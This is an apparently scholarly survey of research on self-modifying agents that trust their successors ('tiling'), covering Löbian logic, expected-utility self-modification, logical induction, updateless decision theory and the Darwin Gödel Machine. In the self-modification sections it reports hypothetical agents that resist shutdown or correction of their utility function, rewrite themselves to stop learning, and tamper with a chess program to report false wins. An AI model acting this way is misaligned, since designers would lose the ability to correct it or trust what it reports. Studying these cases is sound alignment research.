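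*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, called the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory". But they solved both of the example problems then available, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which made it harder to see what was still wrong with them.

### Acting on what is assertible

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) tries changing what counts as permission to act. The paper starts with an agent that may take an action once it has proved some sentence φ. If an assistant that uses the same formal system reports a proof of φ, the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from acting until it has checked the whole proof.

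Weaver shows that it is not enough to let the agent act on "φ is provable" as well as on φ. The agent might prove that either φ is true or φ is provable, without being able to prove which. Proving either one would permit the action, but proving the combined statement would not. The agent might also need to know that something holds for every number n, but be able to prove only that each case has a proof. No consistent system containing PA can always get from "every case has a proof" to "every case holds". Such a system can prove that, for every number, there is a proof that the number does not encode a contradiction in the system. If it could conclude from this that no number encodes a contradiction, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

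Weaver's solution adds a symbol for "assertible", written here as As(φ), which means that φ has a perfect rational justification. This is a broader idea than having a proof in one particular formal system. The main axioms are:

- φ → As(φ). If φ is true, it is assertible. (In Weaver's reading, to have φ is to have a proof of it, and anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one.)
- As(φ or ψ) holds exactly when As(φ) or As(ψ) does, and the same goes for "and".
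- If As(φ(n)) holds for every n, then As(for every n, φ(n)).
- If As(φ → ψ), then As(φ) → As(ψ).

The system omits the reverse principle, As(φ) → φ, and for sentences about assertibility it gives up the law that every sentence is either true or false. Weaver needs both restrictions to avoid a version of the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, it is assertible by the first axiom, and also not assertible, so the system refutes L. With the reverse principle, As(L) would imply L, so the system could also prove that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so the system would prove both L and its negation.

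The system can prove, as a single sentence, that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because "assertible" is weaker than "true" when the system has no principle that As(φ), meaning "φ is assertible", implies φ. Weaver adds a rule that if φ permits an action, As(φ) permits it too. An agent that learns that φ is provable can therefore infer As(φ) and act. It can also infer As(φ) if it has proved "φ or φ is provable", since either half implies As(φ).

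This would be dangerous if the system could prove that false statements are assertible. Weaver proves that it cannot do so for statements of arithmetic, as long as the starting theory is sound. Consistency is not enough, because if the starting theory is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and an agent following the rule could write any pair into the registers.

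So far the assistant only proves theorems. A successor that acts is harder, because the first agent has to approve in advance every judgment the successor will make. Weaver suggests avoiding this problem by forbidding the second agent to act. For a self-modifying machine, he writes, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The register agent could then replace its suggester with anything, but it could not replace its verifier. This weakens the original problem, since the agent never has to approve a new decision-maker.

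For successors that do act, Weaver offers what he calls a nonstandard construction. It adds symbols k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on for numbers, with k₁ = k₂ + 1, k₂ = k₃ + 1, and so on forever. No ordinary whole numbers fit, because a sequence of them cannot go down forever. But any finite part of the list is consistent, so the whole list is consistent. The first agent may act if it proves a statement that puts k₁ layers of "it is assertible that" in front of its goal. Its successor needs only k₂ layers. If the successor acts, the system has a proof with k₂ layers, and since everything the system proves is assertible, the first agent can add another layer to get k₁.

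All these agents reason in the same system, so this construction tiles. But an agent can never infer from its nested claims of assertibility that the goal will be achieved, and the rule seems to allow an endless chain of agents, each activating the next. Weaver found the two constructions in the tiling paper clever but nonstandard in flavour, and thought this was probably unavoidable unless the problem changed.

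### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Another proposal from 2013 lets an agent describe its own beliefs almost exactly. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that there is a way to assign a probability P(φ) to every sentence of a language that can itself talk about P, such that the following holds for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

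Under the probabilistic reflection principle, an agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is certain that the probability it gives φ is between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7. It need not be certain of the exact value.

The agent avoids paradox because it is uncertain about the exact values of its own probabilities. Consider a sentence L that is equivalent to "P(L) < 0.5". If P(L) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that P(L) is above 0.5 and therefore that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. If P(L) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that L is true, so P(L) would be 1. But P(L) can be exactly 0.5. The agent is then certain that P(L) is extremely close to 0.5, but gives only even odds that it is below 0.5.

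The agent still cannot define truth for its own language, but it can approximate a definition with arbitrarily small error. This suggested that it might also come close enough to trusting its own reasoning, and that of a successor with the same beliefs.

These agents can procrastinate too. The post on reflective oracles shows this with a simpler device derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle is an imaginary machine that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. In borderline cases it may answer at random. Let Bₙ be the event that agent n or a later agent presses the button. Agent n must press the button if the probability of Bₙ₊₁ is below 1. Otherwise it may press or not.

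Suppose the probability of Bₙ is below 1. Then the probability of Bₙ₊₁ is also below 1, because Bₙ includes it. So agent n must press the button, which makes the probability of Bₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. Bₙ must therefore be certain for every n. No agent then has to press the button, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if none of them does. In that case, each agent's beliefs are coherent, but every agent is wrong that the button will be pressed. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* still counts both Christiano's logic and reflective oracles as candidate solutions to the tiling problem, because they allow a kind of trust in successors that agents which do press the button lack.

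### Giving up a principle about belief

Löb's theorem depends on a few assumptions, so a logic in which one of them fails may escape it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this idea to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. The most popular of these assume positive introspection, that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. This corresponds to the assumption in Löb's theorem that if T proves φ, T also proves that it proves φ. If the logic also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem follows, and the usual assumption that the agent's beliefs are consistent then leads to a contradiction.

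Ahrenbach drops positive introspection. In the stronger of his two logics, an agent believes φ only if, for all it believes, it might know φ, and in the weaker, only if, for all it knows, it might know φ. He argues that this modesty suits agents with incomplete information, and he proves that the standard derivation of Löb's theorem no longer works.

Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge has another problem. It keeps the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know δ". If the agent knew δ, then δ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent does not know δ, and so proves δ itself. But the agent knows every theorem, so it also knows δ, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it doesn't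 use positive introspection. Since Ahrenbach insists that a realistic logic must allow self-referential sentences, his logics seem safe from Löb's theorem but not from contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to his treatment of belief, because a belief can be false.

Even a repaired version would not solve the original problem. Ahrenbach does not model successors. Also, an agent that acts on formal proofs can't drop introspection, because Peano arithmetic proves the corresponding principle about provability. Designers would have to build an agent that acts on beliefs defined by something other than formal provability, and explain why those beliefs are reliable enough to act on.

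### Proving that proofs will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) keeps ordinary proofs but changes what the agent has to prove. The agent proves that every successor will come with a proof of safety, rather than proving directly that every successor is safe. Payor credits the idea to a commenter who suggested it 13 years earlier.

In his toy problem, a program is either offered chocolate, which it should take, or shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. A program is good if every program in every finite chain of successors starting with it takes the chocolate. A natural design always takes the chocolate, and accepts a program Y as its successor exactly when T proves that Y is good. This design can't accept a copy of itself. To prove the copy good, T would have to prove, for every program Y, that if T proves Y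 good, then Y is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that a program that refuses chocolate is good.

Payor replaces "good" with a different property, called good′ here:

X is good′ if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good′.

The definition mentions good′ only inside a statement about what T proves, so it can be constructed by the same method that produces self-referential sentences in arithmetic. The new design takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good′. To show that this design is good′, T has to prove that whenever T proves Y good′, T proves Y good′. This is trivial, so the design accepts a copy of itself, and that copy accepts another.

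Designers who believe that T is sound can turn this into a guarantee. The first program takes the chocolate, and T proves that each successor it accepts is good′. If T is sound, that successor really is good′, so it takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that T proves good′. The same reasoning applies to every later successor. But the program cannot prove that T is sound. It shows only that each program its successors accept will have a proof in T, and the designers assume that what T proves is true.

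This construction has fewer drawbacks than the earlier ones. The agents can use PA or any other sound theory without ever moving to a weaker one, and they hold no strange beliefs. The new design also accepts everything the original design accepted, including the original design. One reader worried that several properties might fit the definition of good′, so that programs built on different versions would reject one another. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that, by Löb's theorem, T proves all the versions equivalent.

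But Payor's agent still lacks reflective trust, and its trust in other machines is brittle. Suppose another program accepts Y when T proves that T proves Y good′. If T is sound, this program accepts the same successors as Payor's, so it is just as safe. Payor's program still rejects it, because T cannot remove the extra layer of proof. Payor calls the fix quite specific to the problem, since it works by adding a layer just before another program searches for a proof. He would prefer a theory of self-trust from which the fix followed naturally.

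The method also suits only goals that require something never to happen. Suppose a program counts as good′ if it presses a button or hands over to successors that T proves good′. By Löb's theorem, a program that always hands over to a copy of itself would count as good′, even though no copy would ever press the button. This doesn't matter when the goal is to guarantee that no successor ever refuses chocolate or makes a losing write.

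One commenter proposed accepting a small chance of failure at each generation, as long as the chances shrink fast enough that the whole chain almost certainly stays safe. Payor agreed that a realistic agent might want this, but asked why it should trust the probabilities about safety. He thought logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, came closest to an answer, though its guarantees hold only in the long run.

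Some later work on tiling has abandoned proofs about individual actions. *seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to join a project on trust between agents, calls trying to prove a safety property for every action worse than proving properties of the whole system. Researchers would also prove that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false.

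## Self-modification in agents that maximize expected utility

An agent that maximizes expected utility takes whichever option it estimates to be best, and rewriting its own program is one of those options. It does not need a proof before it acts, so the Löbian obstacle does not apply to it. However, its estimates might favour a successor with a different goal or a worse way of making decisions.

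Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent would keep its goal, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and described two kinds of agent for which it fails.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

At each step in Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy that will determine its next action, which may be the policy it already has. A policy is a rule that turns everything the agent has done and observed so far into an action. In another version of the model, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, which its next self acts to maximize.

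Ordinary learning does not count as a change of policy, because a program that learns still follows a single rule that maps its history to its next move.

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. Its total utility is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

The value of a rewrite then depends on which utility function scores the future and on which policy the agent expects to be in charge there. Everitt and colleagues define three agents:

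- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but calculates as if its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

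For a realistic agent, the value of taking an action a and switching to a policy π′ is

Q(a, π′) = E[ u + γV(π′) ],

where u is the utility of the current step and V(π′) is the value, by the agent's present utility function, of letting π′ run from the next step onwards.

Their example is a general-purpose agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens.

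Suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent expects an average of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing as it does now, and that an agent indifferent to chess would average 0.05. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that it can make its usual move in the same step as it gives the command. The three agents would value their options like this:

| Agent | Keep the utility function | Switch to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
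| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent gives the command because no option can be worth more than 10. Every chess move is then equally good to it. It may not care whether anyone shuts it down, or in the worst case it may care only about surviving and stopping people from restoring the old utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may give the command by accident. The realistic agent refuses because its next self would have no reason to win at chess and would do badly by its current utility function.

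### What a realistic agent preserves

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only modifications that are harmless by its original utility function. They assume that its first policy, π₁, maximizes realistic value exactly, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves. Let πₜ be the policy the agent has reached by step t, and let h be everything that has happened on the way there. Then

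Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is value by the original utility function. The action that the current policy picks is worth exactly as much as the one that the original policy would have picked in the same situation.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy chooses perfectly, and consider a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this successor is worth strictly less than the original policy, and the agent does not pick it. The successor it picks must therefore choose perfectly after every possible next observation, and the same argument applies to that successor's choice.

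Hibbard had proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value, and he showed that it never changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues let their agent rewrite itself whenever the rewrite is at least as good as the alternatives, so it can accept a program that behaves the same way but runs faster.

Like a Gödel machine, an agent that maximizes expected utility can also accept a program that nobody can read, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's code stays readable. The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A chess agent that always opens with the king's pawn could switch to a successor that plays terribly after any other opening. The agent would lose nothing, but designers who tested the successor from an unusual position might find that it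 plays badly.

Everitt and colleagues define realistic value as expected utility under the agent's original utility function, so they call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by that function. The calculation also uses the agent's own probabilities, so the theorem is mainly about how the agent itself rates its successors. Designers who wrote the agent by hand could check part of this by reading which of the three ways of valuing a rewrite it uses. They could not confirm by reading it that it always finds the best option, and in a trained network they might not find an explicit value calculation.

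Even a perfectly stable goal may not be what designers want. If they specified the utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its utility function gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because the later functions look like mistakes by its present one. The agent may also remove any routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, since such actions usually lower its expected utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, since this would change the agent's inputs but not its utility function.

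### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real agent always finds the best option in a complicated world. One might hope that an agent that comes close would lose very little by being able to rewrite itself, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that it can eventually lose everything. They kept the same model and gave the agent one of four defects:

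- An ε-optimizer chooses options whose value may fall short of the best by up to ε.
- An ε-misaligned agent chooses perfectly by its own utility function, which is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ε-ignorant agent chooses perfectly given its beliefs, but the probabilities it gives to its next observation are wrong by up to ε. (Everitt and colleagues use "ignorant" for something else.)
- An impatient agent chooses perfectly but has a discount factor that is too low.

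For the first three, the table gives the most value the agent can lose from step t onwards, with an example where γ is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and the maximum is 10.

| Defect | Largest possible loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at every step |

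Only the first of these losses grows with time, and it grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. It grows because discounting gives the distant future little weight in the agent's present decisions. In the example, the agent could switch at the start to a successor that does everything right for 66 steps and earns nothing from step 67 onwards. This loses 10 units of value measured at step 67, but only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, measured at step 1. An agent whose mistakes can lose up to 0.01 units of value could therefore make this switch.

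A fixed agent whose errors stay within ε in every situation does not have this problem, because it still runs the same decision procedure at step 67. A rewrite can install a procedure whose errors have no such limit. Tětek and colleagues show that the formula does not greatly overstate the possible loss, since some agents lose at least γ times as much as it allows. The formula also averages over what the agent might observe, so after a sufficiently rare observation the agent could lose everything much sooner.

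Agents with wrong beliefs or a wrong utility function do not deteriorate in this way. They still optimize perfectly given those beliefs and that utility function, so they choose successors that do too, and their original error stays the same size. The same is true of impatient agents, although a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the right one is 0.99, and must choose between 1 unit per step for seven steps followed by nothing, and nothing for seven steps followed by 1 unit per step forever. It values these at about 5.2 and 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the right discount factor, the two options are worth about 6.8 and 93.2.

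Tětek and colleagues stress that their results do not mean every imperfect optimizer will end up this badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody can correct it, and that its errors may be as harmful as their size permits. Random errors might be much less damaging. But knowing that it makes mistakes would not necessarily help the agent, because its reasoning about them could be wrong by just as much.

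The rate of decline depends heavily on how patient the agent is. Suppose designers want the possible loss at step 1,001 to stay below 1% of the maximum. If γ is 0.999, the agent's errors at the start must be smaller than about 0.4% of the maximum. If γ is 0.9, they must be smaller than about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of the maximum. The theorem limits the agent's actual loss of value, regardless of how the agent rates its successor. If designers knew ε, they could calculate before the agent runs how many steps the loss is guaranteed to stay below a chosen limit. But there is no established way to measure ε for an agent that acts in the real world.

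### Trust in later beliefs

Some of an agent's mistakes come from unfinished calculations. A perfect expected-utility maximizer knows every consequence of its beliefs at once, including what a successor's program will output. A real agent has to work these consequences out over time, and needs reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that produces such probabilities.

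A logical inductor revises its probabilities each day, and the definition treats them as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and traders are efficient programs that buy and sell shares. An algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

Such an algorithm can learn to trust a formal system from experience. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor that learns from proofs in PA becomes almost certain, as the number of days n increases, that PA contains no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor comes to trust ZFC in the same way, although ZFC is stronger than PA. The inductor never becomes certain that PA contains no proof of a contradiction of any length. Its trust is therefore weaker than the soundness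 schema, which Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving about itself, but it covers any proof that a physical machine could produce.

The inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. The probability it gives a statement today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give that statement on a later day, so today's probability already reflects any rise in confidence it expects.

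That alone is not much trust. Suppose the inductor gives φ a probability of 0.5 and thinks that its later probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, as it should be. But the inductor might also believe that φ is false whenever its later probability is 0.9, in which case it expects its later self to be badly wrong. The self-trust property rules this out. Roughly, for any threshold p,

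P_today( φ | P_later(φ) > p ) ≥ p.

If the inductor learns that its later self will be more than 90% confident in φ, it becomes at least about 90% confident now.

The inequality cannot hold exactly. Let φ be the statement "my later probability for φ is below 0.5". If the inductor learned that this probability will be above 0.5, it would know that φ is false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a later paper on the same theory, avoids the contradiction by giving today's inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. (The probabilistic reflection principle avoids paradox in a similar way.)

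This kind of self-trust still falls short of a tiling theorem because it holds in the limit and isn't guaranteed on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could ruin an inductor's beliefs on day 23, for example by setting every probability to 0, and the algorithm would still meet the definition. Designers can prove before the algorithm runs that its self-trust will become well founded, but not that this will happen by the day it considers its first important rewrite.

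The later self in the theorem is also the same algorithm after more thinking. An agent that rewrites itself may want to install a different algorithm, and it needs to judge both how accurate that algorithm's beliefs would be and how well it would choose actions. Markets give poor information about this because the agent observes the results of only the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that a rewrite would be a disaster, it will never make the rewrite and may never discover the mistake.

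A limited theorem holds for an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions each day. In the limit, the agent expects no gain from handing its next c choices to another efficient algorithm, where c is a fixed number. But the theorem applies only to algorithms that ignore both the environment and the agent's beliefs, so the agent can write out their actions in advance. Under the Vingean principle, researchers should not rely on successors this predictable. The proof also assumes that the agent would still judge its options well after a series of actions it would not normally take.

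Letting c grow as the agent gets older doesn't work either. The agent's trust in each future choice grows at a different rate, so on any given day there may be some later choices that it does not yet trust. The agent is a little like someone who is sure they would reach a distant island if they swam steadily, but stays on shore because they are not sure they would keep swimming.

### Updateless decision theory

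Demski and colleagues tried to prove tiling theorems for agents that act, starting with idealized ones. They divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if, given a list of possible modifications to the other, it prefers none of them to leaving the other unchanged. The two moments can belong to different agents, and Demski and colleagues hope the theory will eventually also cover people who trust an AI and an AI that lets people correct it.

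In one model, a policy assigns an action to each possible observation, and an observation includes the agent's memory. Some actions are self-modifying: they force the policy to give certain responses to certain observations. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. If a robot could rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart would be pretending to use the iron. A self-modifying policy therefore has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. It is found by replacing each self-modifying action with its counterpart and writing the forced responses directly into the policy.

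Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads.

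Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that reasons from what it now knows refuses. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so the same agent would have chosen to rewrite itself into one that pays. Its way of making decisions therefore does not tile. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

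Dai produced two versions of the theory. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy in one calculation, while UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time:

UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest E[ u | my policy is π ].

UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the action a with the highest E[ u | my response to o is a ].

Both use the agent's original probabilities, before any observation has changed them.

UDT 1.1 tiles under one assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. The agent therefore must not expect to be rewarded or punished for how it thinks. A self-modifying policy is then worth exactly as much as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues admit that this result is rather empty, because a single calculation settles every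 response in advance and the agent at one time never has to trust itself at another. A powerful agent could not plan this way, because it has to do new thinking in new situations.

An agent using UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions until later, so its decisions can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and presses again, knowing that this is the second press. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability q to its other press being red, then pressing red is worth $5q and pressing green is worth $10(1 − q). When q is 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green $1, so it presses red. If it could modify itself to make its second press green, it would prefer to do that and press green the first time, because it would then earn $10.

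Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers the action separately. Together with Policy Fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the agent's trust in its own decisions then comes almost entirely from what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that those decisions are good, rather than from reasoning about how it makes them.

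### How UDT 1.0 comes to trust itself

The main theorem makes the agent do some of this reasoning. Demski and colleagues replace the earlier assumptions with five others:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and cannot force another self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: making a modification is worth the same as taking its harmless twin, given that the agent's policy already includes the forced response.
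- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent could calculate the best combination of an action now and a response later. If it knows only that its later response will be whatever this calculation selects, it must expect to do at least as well as if it knew the response itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination.
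- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it always does what UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know what that will be.

The agent can then compare a modification with leaving itself alone:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as its harmless twin together with the forced response.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a non-modifying action now and any response later.
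3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is worth no more than the best non-modifying action now, given that the later response will be whatever the joint calculation selects.
4. By Action Coordination, UDT 1.0 would select the same later response on its own.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will respond in this way, so it can drop the condition.

The modification is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. This argument is consistent with the Vingean principle, because the agent never needs to know which response its later self will choose.

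Most of the difficulty is now in the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Without this assumption, the agent in the registers example can prefer to modify itself. Suppose it has already found that 2 and 6 solve a puzzle, and expects to face the same puzzle tomorrow. If it leaves itself alone, it will have to search again, and it thinks the search has an even chance of finishing in time. It therefore values leaving the choice to its later self at only $10, but values forcing tomorrow's response to be 2 and 6 at $20, so it prefers the modification. The theorem excludes this result only by assuming that the agent values its later search at the full $20.

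Action Coordination is also a strong assumption. It excludes the two buttons, where red can look best on its own although the best combination is green twice. Limited Self-Modification is the most obvious restriction, since a real rewrite usually changes a program's response to a great many observations. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to relax it considerably, but not to remove every limit. An agent that learns from experience cannot learn how well a permanent change works out, because it never reaches a point at which it has seen all the consequences. (Limits of this sort have some affinity with proposals to keep part of an agent fixed.)

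All the expected values in these theorems come from the agent's own probabilities, which Demski and colleagues describe as subjective beliefs and not facts about the situation. The theorems therefore concern the agent's confidence in itself. An agent with absurd beliefs could meet every assumption, never want to change and still do great harm. Designers who proved that their agent met the assumptions could predict that it would have no positive reason to rewrite its way of making decisions, but they would need other evidence that this way was good.

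Demski and colleagues present the results as mathematical sketches and want to rebuild them on logical induction, so that the agent no longer has to know so much about its own calculations. But an updateless agent relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The researchers want the agent to use what it has since worked out, unless it has a good reason not to.

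In a variation on Omega's game, Omega uses a biased coin and lets the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, UDT 1.1 pays whenever the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the practice flips and pays as if the coin were fair. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but what counts as an observation is less clear when an agent learns by calculating. Another problem is that a complete description of the inductor's beliefs is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat devised a modified inductor that deals with this second problem, but a tiling theorem based on it is still a conjecture.

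### An attempt to replace perfect knowledge with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated working note that cites a manuscript from September 2025, tries to weaken the assumptions of the main theorem. It first lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by a limited amount. If the agent undervalues its later choice by up to ε, it can prefer a modification by at most ε, because the other steps of the argument do not enlarge the error. In the register example, ε is $10, which is exactly how much the agent gains by forcing its later response.

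The note's next case is an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. The analysis uses a theory of bounded rationality by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in which an agent tests claims about how much reward each option will bring. Under further conditions on what the agent learns, its average preference for self-modification falls towards zero.

An average can be close to zero even when serious failures continue. Suppose the agent strongly prefers a harmful rewrite on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and never on any other day. By day 1,048,576, this has happened on only 21 days, so the average is close to zero, but the preference will keep recurring forever. If the rewrite is permanent, the first occasion may be enough to cause lasting harm. The quantities in the argument are also the agent's own estimates, which helps the agent apply the argument to itself but gives designers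 no date after which they could rely on it.

The agent also needs a substitute for perfect knowledge of how its decisions are related. One option is to assume that its response to one observation gives no information about its response to another. A weaker condition guarantees only that the agent will settle on the best policy within a limited class, which may not include the best policy overall. The note's third option needs no such assumption about the structure of the rewards, but the agent must commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

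Exploration can be expensive. If each register holds eight bits, 65,533 of the possible settings lose $1,000 each, so trying them all once would cost about $65.5 million. This cost disappears from the long-run average because exploration becomes rarer, but most of it would still count for an agent that discounts the future. As Everitt and colleagues warned, such an agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. But the note argues that the agent can learn about irreversible rewrites without carrying them out, by trying the harmless twin together with the forced response.

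*Tiling Without Omniscience* keeps the rule that a modification changes only one response, and assumes that the agent and its successor share one learning process with one set of probabilities. It leaves open the case where the successor learns separately. The agent would then have to judge a successor whose beliefs may differ from its own, and the note's proof would need a new way to compare them.

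## What has happened when trained agents rewrote their own software

The theory of tiling describes agents whose decision procedures people could write out in full. Today's agents that rewrite their own software are usually built around a trained language model, which their designers could not understand even before the first rewrite. Editing the scaffold, the software around the model, costs much less than retraining the model. Many of these agents therefore keep rewriting their scaffold, which people can read, and leave the model unchanged.

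Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that one advantage of editing the scaffold is that people can directly inspect a changed prompt, memory or piece of code and compare it with the previous version. But if two versions of a model behave differently, finding out why can take further controlled experiments.

### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI moved away from its early work on designed agents in stages. In May 2016 it announced that half of its research team would spend most of their time, for at least a year, on aligning advanced systems that resemble machine learning systems. Work on the older agenda continued. In November 2018 Soares described a newer programme that included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights. MIRI wanted the alternative to be transparent from the start, so it was still pursuing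 design-time transparency. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI didn't claim in the update that anyone had removed the Löbian obstacle or shown that it was unimportant, and some researchers, including Payor and Demski and colleagues in 2025, went on studying how agents could trust their successors.

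### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the original Gödel machine's aim of self-improvement but dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help. They argue that such proof is impossible in practice for real AI systems. For example, a testing tool that suits an agent in one setting may confuse it in another. Their machine instead makes the change and measures what happens.

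It begins with a single coding agent, made of a frozen language model and a small scaffold. The model is a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and "frozen" means that its weights never change. The scaffold gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them. Each round then has five steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, and describes one general improvement to the parent's scaffold.
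3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The machine tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few descendants. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

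1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

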